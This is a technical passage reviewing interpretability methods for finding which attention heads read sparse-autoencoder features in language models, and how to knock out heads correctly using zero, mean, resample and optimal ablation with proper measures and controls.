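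Here $\lVert W_K\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W_K$, and $d_{\text{model}}$ is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. Random directions score exactly 1 on average. Replacing $W_K$ with $W_Q$ gives the score for queries, and replacing it with $W_O W_V$ gives the score for values.

If a head in GPT-2 small had a key matrix that responded equally to each of the 64 dimensions it reads, scores could range from 0 to 12, and about 95% of random directions would score between 0.7 and 1.3. If a feature scored 3 in this head and close to 1 in the other 143, this head would be a promising candidate reader. Real matrices stretch some dimensions more than others, which widens the spread of scores, so it's safer to compare the feature's score with those of a few thousand random directions in the same head.

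A head may amplify $d$ more than random directions only because it amplifies SAE features in general. Comparing $d$ with other decoder vectors from the same SAE shows whether the head amplifies this feature more than others.

Length is a reasonable guide on the value side, where the head copies the feature from any position it attends to. It is less useful for queries and keys, which only matter in combination. A long key changes attention only if some token's query has a nonzero dot product with it. In the head that attends from "France" to foreign cities, a long key for French cities would suggest that the feature matters, but we would need its dot product with the query for "France" to see that it lowers attention. Also, in many recent models, including Llama-3.1-8B, several heads share one key matrix, so the length of $W_K d$ can't be used to tell them apart.

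### Scoring pairs of features

Liu and Deng score pairs. They take decoder vectors from an SAE at the end of one layer and the query and key matrices of a head in the next:

$$q_a = W_Q\, n(d_a), \qquad k_b = W_K\, n(d_b), \qquad s_{ab} = \frac{q_a \cdot k_b}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The function $n$ is the normalisation that precedes the attention layer, applied to each decoder vector separately. Apart from this separate normalisation, $s_{ab}$ is one term of Kamath and colleagues' attention-score decomposition, with both features' strengths set to 1. An SAE with 16,384 features gives about 268 million such scores for each head.

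A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the sign of a raw score means little. The average scores in Llama-3.1-8B are negative in almost every layer, but this doesn't mean that features mostly repel attention. Liu and Deng apply a softmax to each row of the table, as if feature $a$ were a querying token and every feature in the dictionary were a token it could attend to. They call a feature a *query specialist* if, in at least one head, its ten largest shares of attention add up to more than 0.95. A *key hub* is a feature that receives an average share above 0.25 from the ten features that attend to it most.

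Key hubs make up 6% of features in Gemma-2-9B and 0.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, while query specialists make up 54% and 10%. Since more than half of Gemma's features are query specialists in at least one head, that label alone gives little information about a feature. But few features qualify in any one head, so the list of heads where a feature qualifies is still informative.

### Testing the scores by removal

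To test the labels, Liu and Deng took up to 100 flagged features from each sampled layer and ran the model on the text that activated each one most. They subtracted the feature from the residual stream at the token where it peaked, then measured the effect on the head for which they had flagged it. For query specialists, they measured how much the head's attention from that token shifted, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For key hubs, they measured the change in the head's average attention from later tokens to that position. As a control, they repeated each removal with an unflagged feature that was active at the same token and had a decoder vector of nearly the same length.

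The 35 sweeps each covered one type of feature in one layer of one model. Removing the flagged feature changed the targeted attention far more than removing its match did. The median ratio between the two effects ranged from 43 to 2,161 across the query sweeps and from 9 to 37 across the key sweeps. In every sweep, the flagged feature had the larger effect in at least 88% of pairs.

Nothing sits between the end of one layer and the attention heads of the next, so no other component can respond to whole-stream removal first and alter what the head receives. That problem usually makes whole-stream removal a poor test of reading. The key-hub test is especially clean because Liu and Deng removed the feature at only one position, which left the later tokens' queries unchanged. Any change in those tokens' attention to that position therefore came from its key.

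The ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Removing a feature subtracts its decoder vector multiplied by its activation, and Liu and Deng matched only the length of the vector. They tested the flagged feature on the text where it fired most strongly, while the matched feature only had to be active there. If the flagged feature fired ten times as strongly, the ratio could reach 100 even if the head were equally sensitive to both features, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. The squaring may also explain why the query ratios are so much larger than the key ratios, since the square roots of 43 and 2,161 are about 7 and 46.

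The experiment's bigger limitation for mapping readers is that it varies the feature and keeps the head fixed. It shows that the flagged head responds more to flagged features than to others, but mapping a feature's readers requires comparing how many heads respond to one feature. Recording every head in the next layer during the same removals would provide that comparison with little extra computation.

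### What the scores leave out

In a running model, normalisation depends on everything in the stream, not just one decoder vector. Liu and Deng found that skipping normalisation barely changes the ranking of features. Across eight layers of Gemma-2-9B, the average rank correlation between the versions with and without it was at least 0.88. This suggests that the ranking is robust, although neither version uses the scaling the model applies when it processes real text.

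Both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 use rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Rotation doesn't change their lengths, so it doesn't affect $R_K$, but it makes the dot product between a query and a key depend on how far apart the tokens are. The formula for $s_{ab}$ has no distance term, so it can't distinguish a head that attends only to nearby tokens from one that attends to tokens at any distance.

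The scores cover only the next layer, so they miss cases where a head two or more layers later reads a feature. A researcher can multiply the same decoder vector by a later head's matrices, but the layers in between may erase the feature or rewrite it along another direction, and the later head's weights can't be used to tell whether this has happened.

The scores also depend on the SAE's dictionary. If an SAE splits one direction into two features that each carry half of it, each gets half the score, and both may fall below the threshold even though the head reads their sum. The simulated softmax is also stricter than the real one, because each feature in Llama-3.1-8B competes with 32,767 others, while perhaps a few hundred are active in an actual text. Liu and Deng suggest feature splitting and the stricter softmax as reasons why Llama has fewer specialists than Gemma.

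The most serious problem is that two features that match in the weights may never appear in the same text. A head compresses thousands of features into few dimensions, so unrelated features inevitably overlap. If 16,384 features had random keys in 64 dimensions, the best match for any query would have a cosine similarity of about 0.45 by chance.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study from Anthropic's interpretability team, shows such connections in a trained transformer. The researchers trained a one-layer model with a 256-dimensional stream and calculated the direct weights between its tokens, positions, MLP features and output logits. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. The largest weight from the token "IN" to an output goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight affects the output,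 it makes the prediction worse.

They then estimated how much each weight changes the model's output probabilities on real text. The weight to "utions" was about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of weights increased the loss by only 0.01 nats. Some large weights are still informative. For example, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the byte tokens that begin Chinese characters, and those weights do help.

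Another feature in the same model shows how input weights can mislead someone looking for readers. The feature fires on newline tokens, but its weight from the newline token is weak, and its largest positive weights come from position embeddings. Position information also reaches the feature through the attention heads, and this contribution nearly cancels the direct one, leaving a roughly constant bias. Someone who looked only at the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature depends on position. The researchers work mostly with weights onto outputs, but they report the same general pattern for the query-key weights.

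### From weights to a knockout: the global workspace study

The fullest example of using weights to find candidate readers and then testing them by knockout is Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). Gurnee and colleagues argue that Claude models keep a small set of concepts in a form that many parts of the network can use. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness, but the experiments on heads don't depend on that theory.

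They begin by finding directions for concepts that the model could put into words. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A small change there affects the final stream at the same position and at every later position $t'$. Averaging this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts gives a matrix:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

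Multiplying the average Jacobian by the unembedding matrix gives a *J-lens vector* for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for "France" is the direction in which a small change to the residual stream most raises the logit for "France", at the current position or a later one, on average across contexts. Averaging favours concepts the model could mention over those that affect its words in only one setting. The *J-space* consists of sums of a few J-lens vectors with positive coefficients. It appears to hold meaningful content only in a middle band of layers, which Gurnee and colleagues call the workspace layers.

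#### MLP gain

For MLP layers, the *MLP gain* of a direction $v$ is the length of the next block's output when $v$ is its only input, divided by the median output length for random directions. J-lens vectors have a gain of about 1 in early layers, rising to roughly 10 in the workspace layers. The directions that individual neurons write have a gain near 1 throughout.

A high gain suggests that the block reads J-space content but doesn't show which neurons do. Part of the result may come from how the researchers built the vectors, since later layers are likely to amplify a direction that has a large effect on the output. That can't explain all of it, because they built the early-layer vectors the same way and found no gain there. Similarly, the SAE features most closely aligned with a few J-lens vectors have the highest gain, while the less aligned half stay near 1. Gurnee and colleagues call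 the measurement a first-pass approximation because it leaves out the rest of the stream, which can determine whether a neuron fires at all.

Individual neurons' input weights show the same preference. When the researchers matched each neuron to its closest SAE direction from six equal-sized groups, up to 42% of neurons matched a direction in the group most aligned with the J-space, compared with 6% for the least aligned group.

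#### Two scores for heads

Gurnee and colleagues look at each attention head's value path, $W_O W_V$. Their first score, *gain*, is the average length of $W_O W_V v$ over all J-lens vectors $v$, divided by the same average for random directions. Gain is high if the head passes on J-space content strongly.

The second, *label preservation*, is high if the head outputs the same concept it receives. For each J-lens vector, they compare the head's output with every J-lens vector in the set and find where the original ranks. If "France" goes in and the output is closest to "France", the head scores 1 for that vector. If "France" ranks third, it scores one third. They average these scores and compare the average with the head's result for random directions, so that a head that copies everything scores zero.

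They ranked the heads in the workspace layers on both scores, judged each head by the worse of its two ranks, and kept the top 1% as *broadcast heads*. As a check, they repeated the selection for several other sets of directions, including a randomly rotated copy of the J-lens vectors, which has the same internal geometry. The best heads for the rotated copy scored much lower than the broadcast heads, so the high scores depend on how the J-lens vectors line up with the model's weights, not just on how the vectors are arranged relative to one another.

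#### Knocking out the broadcast heads

The researchers then set the broadcast heads' outputs to zero at every token. For comparison, they did the same to equal numbers of random heads from the same layers, with five random draws. They measured three things:

- *Recall of the workspace's contents.* They listed the 25 tokens that the J-lens ranked highest at each position and counted how many stayed in the top 25 after the knockout.
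- *Ordinary prediction.* They counted the positions at which the model's most likely next token changed.
- *Reports of an injected concept.* They added a concept to the model's activations artificially and checked whether the model reported it.

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 tokens retained, most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the predicted token changed | 5% | 2% |
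| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 with all heads intact) | 0.09 | No loss, slight increase |

The third row gives the strongest evidence. Removing the broadcast heads almost stopped the model from reporting injected concepts, but removing equal numbers of random heads from the same layers did not, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. Studdiford and Lupyan did not match their random heads by layer.

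Gurnee and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that the broadcast heads mainly affect what the J-space holds and have little direct influence on the model's output, since ordinary predictions changed much less. Relative to the controls, though, the two effects are about the same size. Removing the broadcast heads lost 33% of the top tokens, 2.4 times the control's 14%, and changed 2.5 times as many predictions as the control did. Recall and changed predictions are measured on different scales, so similar ratios don't prove equal damage, but they don't support a selective effect either.

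Together, the weights and the knockout are good evidence that these heads relay J-space content between positions. The value path is linear once the attention weights are fixed, so a broadcast head that attends to a token where the stream contains "France" will add something close to "France" to the stream at a later token. The head reads the content through its value path and writes it in one step, and the model's reports of injected concepts depend on these heads.

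The experiment is much weaker evidence about reading in general. Zeroing a head removes everything it writes, so the knockout can't show how much of the damage comes from losing J-space content. The experiment also treats the heads as a group, and a few of them might account for most of the effect. More importantly, label preservation excludes readers that transform what they read. Kamath and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that carry information from features for "small" to features for "large" when a prompt asks for the opposite. Such a head reads "small" but would score low on label preservation.

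Both head scores also ignore queries and keys. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues project J-lens vectors through the query, key and value matrices of every head in the next layer, then measure how much the resulting lengths vary between heads. High variation means some heads read the direction much more strongly than others. J-lens vectors show far more variation than random directions through the value matrices, but only somewhat more through the query and key matrices. J-space content may therefore matter more as information that heads carry than as a influence on where they attend, though the knockouts don't test this. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that a broad range of circuits read from and write to the J-space. The evidence for reading is mostly about MLP layers and the value inputs of heads.

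### Weighting connections by activity

If the trouble with raw weights is that they join features that never meet, one remedy is to count how often the features are active together. Researchers at Anthropic do this with a measure called TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution). If $w_{ab}$ is the direct weight from feature $a$ to a later feature $b$, then

$$\text{TWERA}_{ab} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_a z_b]}{\mathbb{E}[z_b]}\; w_{ab}$$

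The fraction is the average strength of $a$ over tokens where $b$ is active, counting tokens more when $b$ is stronger. If the two are never active on the same token, the connection is zero, however large the weight. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a more interpretable substitute for a model's MLP layers described in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner used TWERA to explain why similar-looking features can have different effects. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, two features for "green" were active on the same token. Both fired in similar contexts and promoted green-related words, but suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The first feature's strongest TWERA connections led to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", and the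 second's led to features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

To see whether this generalises, the researchers built ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the correct feature's position on a scale where 0 is first and 1 is last. Guessing would average 0.5. When Claude was given only the texts that activated each feature most, the average was 0.457. Adding the words each feature promotes and the feature's TWERA connections lowered the average to 0.355. In a group of five, this would move the correct feature from an average place of 2.8 to 2.4. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like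 preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

The colour example is still a useful warning that two features with almost the same description can have different readers, so a map made for one may be wrong for the other. TWERA links features to features, so it can suggest which MLP layers use a feature but doesn't identify heads.

### Following a feature through later modules

Instead of counting how often features coincide, a researcher can calculate how each later module would respond to a feature on a particular text. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, do this with derivatives. Let $J^k$ be the matrix of derivatives of module $k$'s output with respect to its input, evaluated while the model runs on that text. (It describes a single module, unlike the averaged matrix $J_\ell$ in the workspace study.) If we ignore paths that pass through more than one module,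 the feature's effect on the logits is approximately

$$W_U\left(d + \sum_{k} J^k d\right)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and the sum runs over all later attention and MLP blocks. The first term is the direct effect. Each $J^k d$ is the response of one module, the change in its output per unit of the feature in its input with everything else in that input fixed. This closely matches the definition of reading, but only for small changes. A neuron that is firmly off can have a derivative near zero even if a strong feature would switch it on.

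Lee and colleagues tested which tokens the full calculation, including longer paths, predicts a feature will promote. They didn't test the individual responses. For each feature, they compared the top 25 predicted tokens with the 25 that rose most when they activated the feature artificially. In GPT-2 small, the average overlap was 15.2%, compared with 12.6% for the direct effect alone. The gain was larger in Gemma-3-270M, from 6.1% to 10.6%. Including later modules helped in all four models they tested, but the predictions still missed most of the tokens.

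They also propose that each layer reads features through its own small subspace. For every pair of layers in GPT-2 small, they fitted a rank-64 map from features in the earlier layer to responses in the later one, $r \approx W d$. The column spaces of maps into the same later layer overlapped much more than those of maps into different layers. A map's column space contains its responses, so this shows that each layer writes its responses in a characteristic subspace. It doesn't establish that the layer reads features through one. Comparing the maps' row spaces, which contain the input directions they respond to, would test that claim.

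### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues' method is the most informative of these about individual heads. It decomposes attention scores using the features' actual strengths in a text, so a pair of features that never occurs together contributes nothing. It also includes the bias terms, which a table of feature pairs omits. In heads that copy names, for instance, the query bias interacts with name features in the keys, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the querying token contains.

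That explains where a head looks, but not whether the result matters. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate how much each head contributes to the link between an earlier feature $a$ at position $j$ and a later feature $b$ at position $i$:

$$z_a(j)\, z_b(i)\; A_{ij}\; d_b^\top W_O W_V d_a$$

They call this the *head loading*. Using SAEs at every layer keeps the calculation manageable because no link runs through a chain of heads in successive layers, though several heads in one layer may still contribute to a link. Without SAEs at every layer, the number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two features.

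In one case, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", but changed its answer to "No" when they replaced "yellow" with "red". The head loadings pointed to two groups of heads that carry information from "banana": concordance heads, which are active when the colour fits, and discordance heads, which are active when it doesn't. The score decomposition showed that a "yellow" feature in the query combined with "banana" features in the key to raise the concordance heads' scores and lower the discordance heads' scores, while "red" had the opposite effect.

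The weights alone show part of this pattern. The eigenvalues of the combined query-key matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ are mostly positive in the concordance heads, so these heads tend to attend where query and key have similar content. In the discordance heads, the eigenvalues are mostly negative. These eigenvalues describe matching in general, and only the decomposition on a real prompt connected the heads to colours and bananas.

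Kamath and colleagues then suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, but only in the query input of the chosen heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed to "No". This is good evidence that at least some of these heads read the colour features through their queries. Because they changed both features at once and in both groups of heads, the experiment doesn't show how much each head depends on each feature.

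A large score for a pair of features doesn't guarantee a large change in attention, because positions compete in the softmax. Suppose a feature raises a position's score by 2. If the position would otherwise have received half of the head's attention, it now gets 88%. If it would have received 0.1%, it now gets only 0.7%, so the same increase in score makes little difference to what the head does.

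## Knocking out an attention head

Correlations and weights identify candidate heads, but neither shows that the model depends on any of them. The usual next step is to knock out the heads, which requires choosing where to intervene, what to replace a head's output with, what to measure, and what to compare the result with. Each choice can change which heads appear to matter, and one common way of intervening is a mistake.

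### Where to cut

Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 small attention layer produces 64 numbers per token, the weighted average of its values. Call this vector $u_h$. The layer puts the 12 vectors end to end, which makes 768 numbers, and multiplies them by one large matrix, the output projection. This is the same as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding up the results:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} u_h + b_O$$

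To remove a head, we set its $u_h$ to zero before the multiplication. Its term becomes zero and the other 11 don't change. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) implements this by putting a switch in front of each term and setting the removed head's switch to 0 at every token position.

Knocking out head 3 requires zeroing its 64 numbers before the layer multiplies the heads' combined 768 numbers by the output matrix. After the multiplication, no 64 numbers belong to head 3, because each number is a sum over all 12 heads. The output also has 768 numbers, so code that zeroes 64 of them by mistake runs without an error.

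Suppose a layer has two heads that produce one number each, $u_1 = 3$ and $u_2 = 1$, and the projection turns them into $u_1 + 2u_2$ and $u_1 - u_2$. The output is (5, 2). Setting $u_1$ to zero before the projection removes head 1 and leaves (2, −1). Zeroing the first entry of the output instead leaves (0, 2), which loses part of each head's contribution and still contains the rest of head 1's.

Huang found this error in existing code and measured its effect in GPT-2 small on a copying task, in which the model sees four random words, then the first three again, and should continue with the fourth. Huang knocked out each of the 144 heads the correct way and the wrong way, and recorded how each knockout changed the model's probability for the right word. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2,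 a smaller relative with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again did not overlap. Someone who cut in the wrong place would have learned nothing about individual heads and would have seen no sign of the error in the output.

A short test catches the problem. Huang's code checks that the knockout zeroes one head's slice of the projection's input, leaves the other slices unchanged, and restores the original output when switched off. TransformerLens, a popular library for intervening on language models, also helps by providing a named access point for the per-head values before the projection. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* uses this access point in its example of zeroing a head.

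Even when done correctly, removing a head changes the residual stream that later heads receive, so they may attend to different tokens. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) prevents this by recording every head's attention weights in a normal run, then reusing them in a second run with the head removed. Later heads then attend to the same tokens as before, though the content they copy can still change. In that study, knockouts with and without the recorded weights gave similar results. When the results differ, the gap shows how much of the head's influence passes through later heads' queries and keys.

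### What to put in the output's place

Let $u(x)$ be the head's output on text $x$. Zero, mean and resample ablation replace it with $0$, with $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[u(x')]$, and with $u(x')$ for a randomly drawn text $x'$. A fourth method, *optimal ablation*, uses the constant that disturbs the model least:

$$c^* = \arg\min_c \mathbb{E}_x\, D\big(M(x),\, M_{u \to c}(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M_{u \to c}(x)$ is its prediction when the constant $c$ replaces the head's output, and $D$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. Li and Janson (2024) proposed this method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They find $c$ by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

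To see how much the choice matters, suppose a head outputs a single number that is 10 on nine texts out of ten and 20 on the tenth, so its mean is 11. Two later components use this number. One copies it into the model's score, and we measure the damage from a knockout as the average squared error in the score. The other is a neuron that switches on when the number exceeds 10.5, and we count how often a knockout puts it in the wrong state.

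| Replacement | Squared error in the copied score | Neuron in the wrong state |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 130 | 10% |
| Mean | 9 | 90% |
| Resample | 18 | 18% |
| Optimal | 9 | 10% |

For the copied score, zero ablation looks more than 14 times as damaging as mean ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a head's output into its mean and its deviation from the mean on each text. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The mean contributes $11^2 = 121$ to the squared error from zero ablation, and the deviation contributes 9.

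A head that reads a feature should respond differently to texts with the feature than to texts without it, and that difference will show up in the deviation of its output from the mean. The constant part of its output can be essential to the model without depending on the feature. Zero ablation removes both parts, so a head can score highly just because later layers rely on its constant output.

Mean ablation can still do badly. In the second column it is by far the worst method, because it gives the neuron an input of 11, which the head never produces and which happens to lie on the wrong side of the threshold. Zero ablation does as well as the optimal constant here only by luck.

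Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a head's output can do damage. *Deletion* removes the information about the text that the head passed to the rest of the model. *Spoofing* inserts false information. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of one half. If we instead insert the component's value from the other input, the classifier will give the wrong label a probability of one, which is much worse than an even split.

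Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum. No replacement chosen without looking at the text can have a smaller average effect, because a random replacement is just a mixture of constants and none of them beats the best one. When the later computation is linear and we measure damage by squared error, the best constant is the mean, as in the first column. More generally, *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives a formula for each entry of the constant from the slope $g_s$ and curvature $\eta_s$ of the loss on each text $x_s$:

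$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s \eta_s\, u(x_s) - \sum_s g_s}{\sum_s \eta_s}$$

The formula gives more weight to texts on which the loss curves more sharply. If the curvature is the same everywhere and the slopes cancel out, it again gives the mean.

The drawback is having to train a constant for every head. Li and Janson also concede that an optimised constant may bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use, at least when applied to many components at once.

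Zero ablation can still be appropriate. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it to measure how far benchmark scores fall when certain heads are removed entirely, so the measured effect should include the loss of the constant part of each head's output. The paper also reports that the versions of mean ablation that were feasible to run often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It presents its zero ablations as a test of sensitivity to removal, not as the one correct measure of a head's effect.

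Heads often attend mostly to the first token, where their output is the same for every text, so Li and Janson don't change the output at that position when they zero a head. They also compute a separate mean for each position, but pool the later positions because only a few of their prompts are that long. If only one prompt reached the last position, the mean there would be that prompt's own value, so the knockout would remove nothing.

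### An induction feature in Gemma-2-2B

In May 2026, a hobbyist with a home graphics card described a case in which the replacement decided the result. The hobbyist had trained an SAE on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that fires when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. To find the head responsible, the hobbyist knocked out the heads of layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences. Each contained a pair of tokens A B, a short gap, and A again, so that the right continuation was B. The table gives the change in the feature's strength for the four heads with published figures:

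| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

With zero ablation, head 3 looked like the source of the feature, and the hobbyist had half-drafted a report describing a circuit of one head and one feature. The evidence for that circuit disappeared when the hobbyist used mean ablation instead.

Head 3 may push the stream towards this feature by about the same amount at every token. Zeroing the head would remove that push, while mean ablation would leave it in place. The push would then be real but unrelated to repetition. This is simpler than the hobbyist's explanation, which is that the model reacts unpredictably because no head output exactly zero in training, though that may also be part of it.

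The choice of texts for the mean could also explain the result. The mean came from the same 2,000 sequences, which all contain a repeat. A mean taken at the second A would include whatever head 3 does in response to repetition, so mean ablation would restore that response. The published code seems to use a single mean over all positions, which would dilute the response without removing it. Taking the mean from similar sequences with no repeat would distinguish between the two explanations.

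The published code attaches the knockout to the output of the whole attention module, then selects a head from that output using four indices, for text, position, head and channel. But TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026), which reproduces the library's source code, shows that this output has only three dimensions. The module has already projected the heads' outputs and added them together. If the hobbyist used that module, the printed code would stop with an error, so it can't be exactly what produced the numbers. The four indices fit the access point before the projection, so the real experiment may have knocked out heads at the right place. If it instead divided the final output among the heads, it contains the mistake Huang describes, and neither column is about individual heads.

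This was one run on one layer, and it tested which head *writes* the feature, by measuring how the strength of a feature downstream of the heads changed when heads were knocked out. The case is still a useful warning, but the same experiment also gave a more reassuring result. When the hobbyist knocked out head 6, a different feature, for parallel phrasing, fell by about 30% under both methods. This agreement is much better evidence than either number alone, though any error in where the knockout was applied would affect both.

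### How far the methods disagree

Li and Janson compared the methods on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as Mary is giving something away. GPT-2 small completes such a sentence with "John". Li and Janson knocked out each of the model's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers in several ways. One of these, *counterfactual ablation*, replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. Li and Janson consider it the best of the earlier methods where it is possible, because the replacement fits the rest of the sentence.

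| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect on the prediction (KL divergence) | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.030 | 0.0035 |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Optimal effect as a share of this method's effect (median component) | 11% | 33% | 18% | 89% | 100% |

For the median component, zero ablation showed about nine times the effect of replacing the output with the best constant. Because both methods remove all information about the text, Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing. The average effects of two common methods, zero and mean ablation, differ by a factor of only 1.4.

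For ranking heads, the middle row matters more than the sizes. Mean and resample ablation ranked the components in roughly the same order as counterfactual ablation, but zero ablation produced quite a different order.

Those results come from a 2019 model and one type of sentence. Later work suggests that the choice of ablation method matters less when researchers remove many components together. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models of up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks. They removed whole circuits, which are sets of components that an automated method had identified as important for a task. The drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97.

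*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) also switched from mean to zero ablation as a check in two Llama models. Removing the selected heads still did the most damage on average. Results were less stable in the opposite test, which keeps only one group of heads and removes the rest. In the larger model, a group that caused little damage when removed scored 69.9 on its own, compared with 64.0 for the selected heads.

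Small differences depend more on the choice of ablation method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether a circuit works better on the band of inputs it was extracted from. Under resample ablation, the circuit had a small but statistically significant advantage in every model. Under mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model, and under zero ablation it vanished, reversing in two models. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation.

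Rankings of single heads don't always depend on the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads in GPT-2 small by how much they take over when others fail, and the ranking stayed stable whether the replacement was zeros, means, resampled values or random noise of matching size. Each score compares the same head in two states of the model, with the same replacement in both, so some of the distortion from the replacement may cancel out. If so, that is a good reason to prefer such comparisons when they suit the research question.

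Many studies still use only one method. Huang used only zero ablation and lists this as a limitation. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) calls zeroing standard but destructive, and says that its main contrast, between two types of model architecture, could reverse under a gentler replacement. Running a second method roughly doubles the computation, which is usually manageable for a single model. If a head matters under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, the most likely explanation is that the model depends on the constant part of the head's output, and the head should move down the list of candidate readers.

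### What to measure

Accuracy often doesn't reveal the effect of a knockout. GPT-2 small got 0.0% of Huang's simple addition problems right, so no knockout could lower its score. It got 99.5% right on the copying task. A knockout that destroyed this ability would lower that score, but one that only reduced the probability the model gave the right word might not change any answers.

Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which changes smoothly in both situations. On the copying task it averaged −0.83 nats, or a probability of about 0.44. A knockout that lowers it by 0.41 nats, the average for the heads Huang eventually selected, would reduce the probability to about 0.29. In a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, a token with that probability can easily still be the model's first choice, so accuracy might not change even though the probability fell by a third. On the addition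 problems, the log-probability averaged −7.44 nats, or a probability of about 0.0006, which could still fall further.

The log-probability of the right answer can also fall because a knockout makes the model less certain about everything, even if the model is no worse at distinguishing the right answer from a wrong one. Studdiford and Lupyan used the difference between the logits of the right answer and a specific wrong answer, which is less sensitive to this problem. But this measure requires a sensible wrong answer, and it ignores changes that affect both logits equally.

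Li and Janson instead measure the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the knockout. This measure doesn't require a known correct answer, and it detects any change in the predictions, including improvements. It works well for testing whether a head does anything on a set of texts, but less well for studying a particular ability, because knocking out a head that affects only punctuation also produces a divergence.

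When testing whether a head reads a feature, comparing texts with and without the feature matters at least as much as the choice of measure. If the head reads the feature and acts on it, removing the head should usually have a larger effect when the feature is present, and a single average over mixed text hides this difference. In the toy model with French and accented letters, zeroing head A lowers the score by 2 in French texts and by 0 in others. Zeroing head B, which reads accents, also lowers the score more in French texts, by 2.7 compared with 0.3 in others. The comparison rules out heads whose effect is the same everywhere, but not heads that respond to something that accompanies the feature.

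### What to compare with

Removing any part of a model may do some harm, so the effect of a knockout means little unless it is compared with the effects of similar knockouts. Huang's study shows how to set up this comparison and how a result can pass one control but fail another.

Huang generated 200 copying problems and used half of them to select the five heads whose removal hurt performance most: L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0. On the other half, removing one of these heads worsened performance by 0.412 nats on average. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 layer-matched sets, which took the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set but excluded the selected heads. The random sets averaged 0.029 nats and the layer-matched sets 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412 nats, which gives a p-value of 0.001 for each control, the smallest that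 1,000 draws allow.

These controls required no extra computation because Huang had already measured every head separately. The score for each random set was the average of five existing numbers. This averaging works only for single knockouts, because the effect of removing five heads at once may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

Ranking heads by induction score would not select these five. Induction heads attend to whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and the best-known ones in GPT-2 small, including L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9, are in the middle of the network. Huang's copying task closely matches what these heads do, yet none of them is in the top five, and four of the top five are in the first two layers.

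An induction score describes where a head attends, while a knockout measures how much worse the model does without the head. Knocking out an early head affects every later layer, including the induction heads there, whereas knocking out one of several similar heads may have little effect because the others may cover for it. Huang tried no replacement other than zeros, so a large effect could also come from the zeros themselves. The layer-matched control rules out the possibility that any early head would have done as much damage, but it doesn't show that the selected heads are involved in copying specifically.

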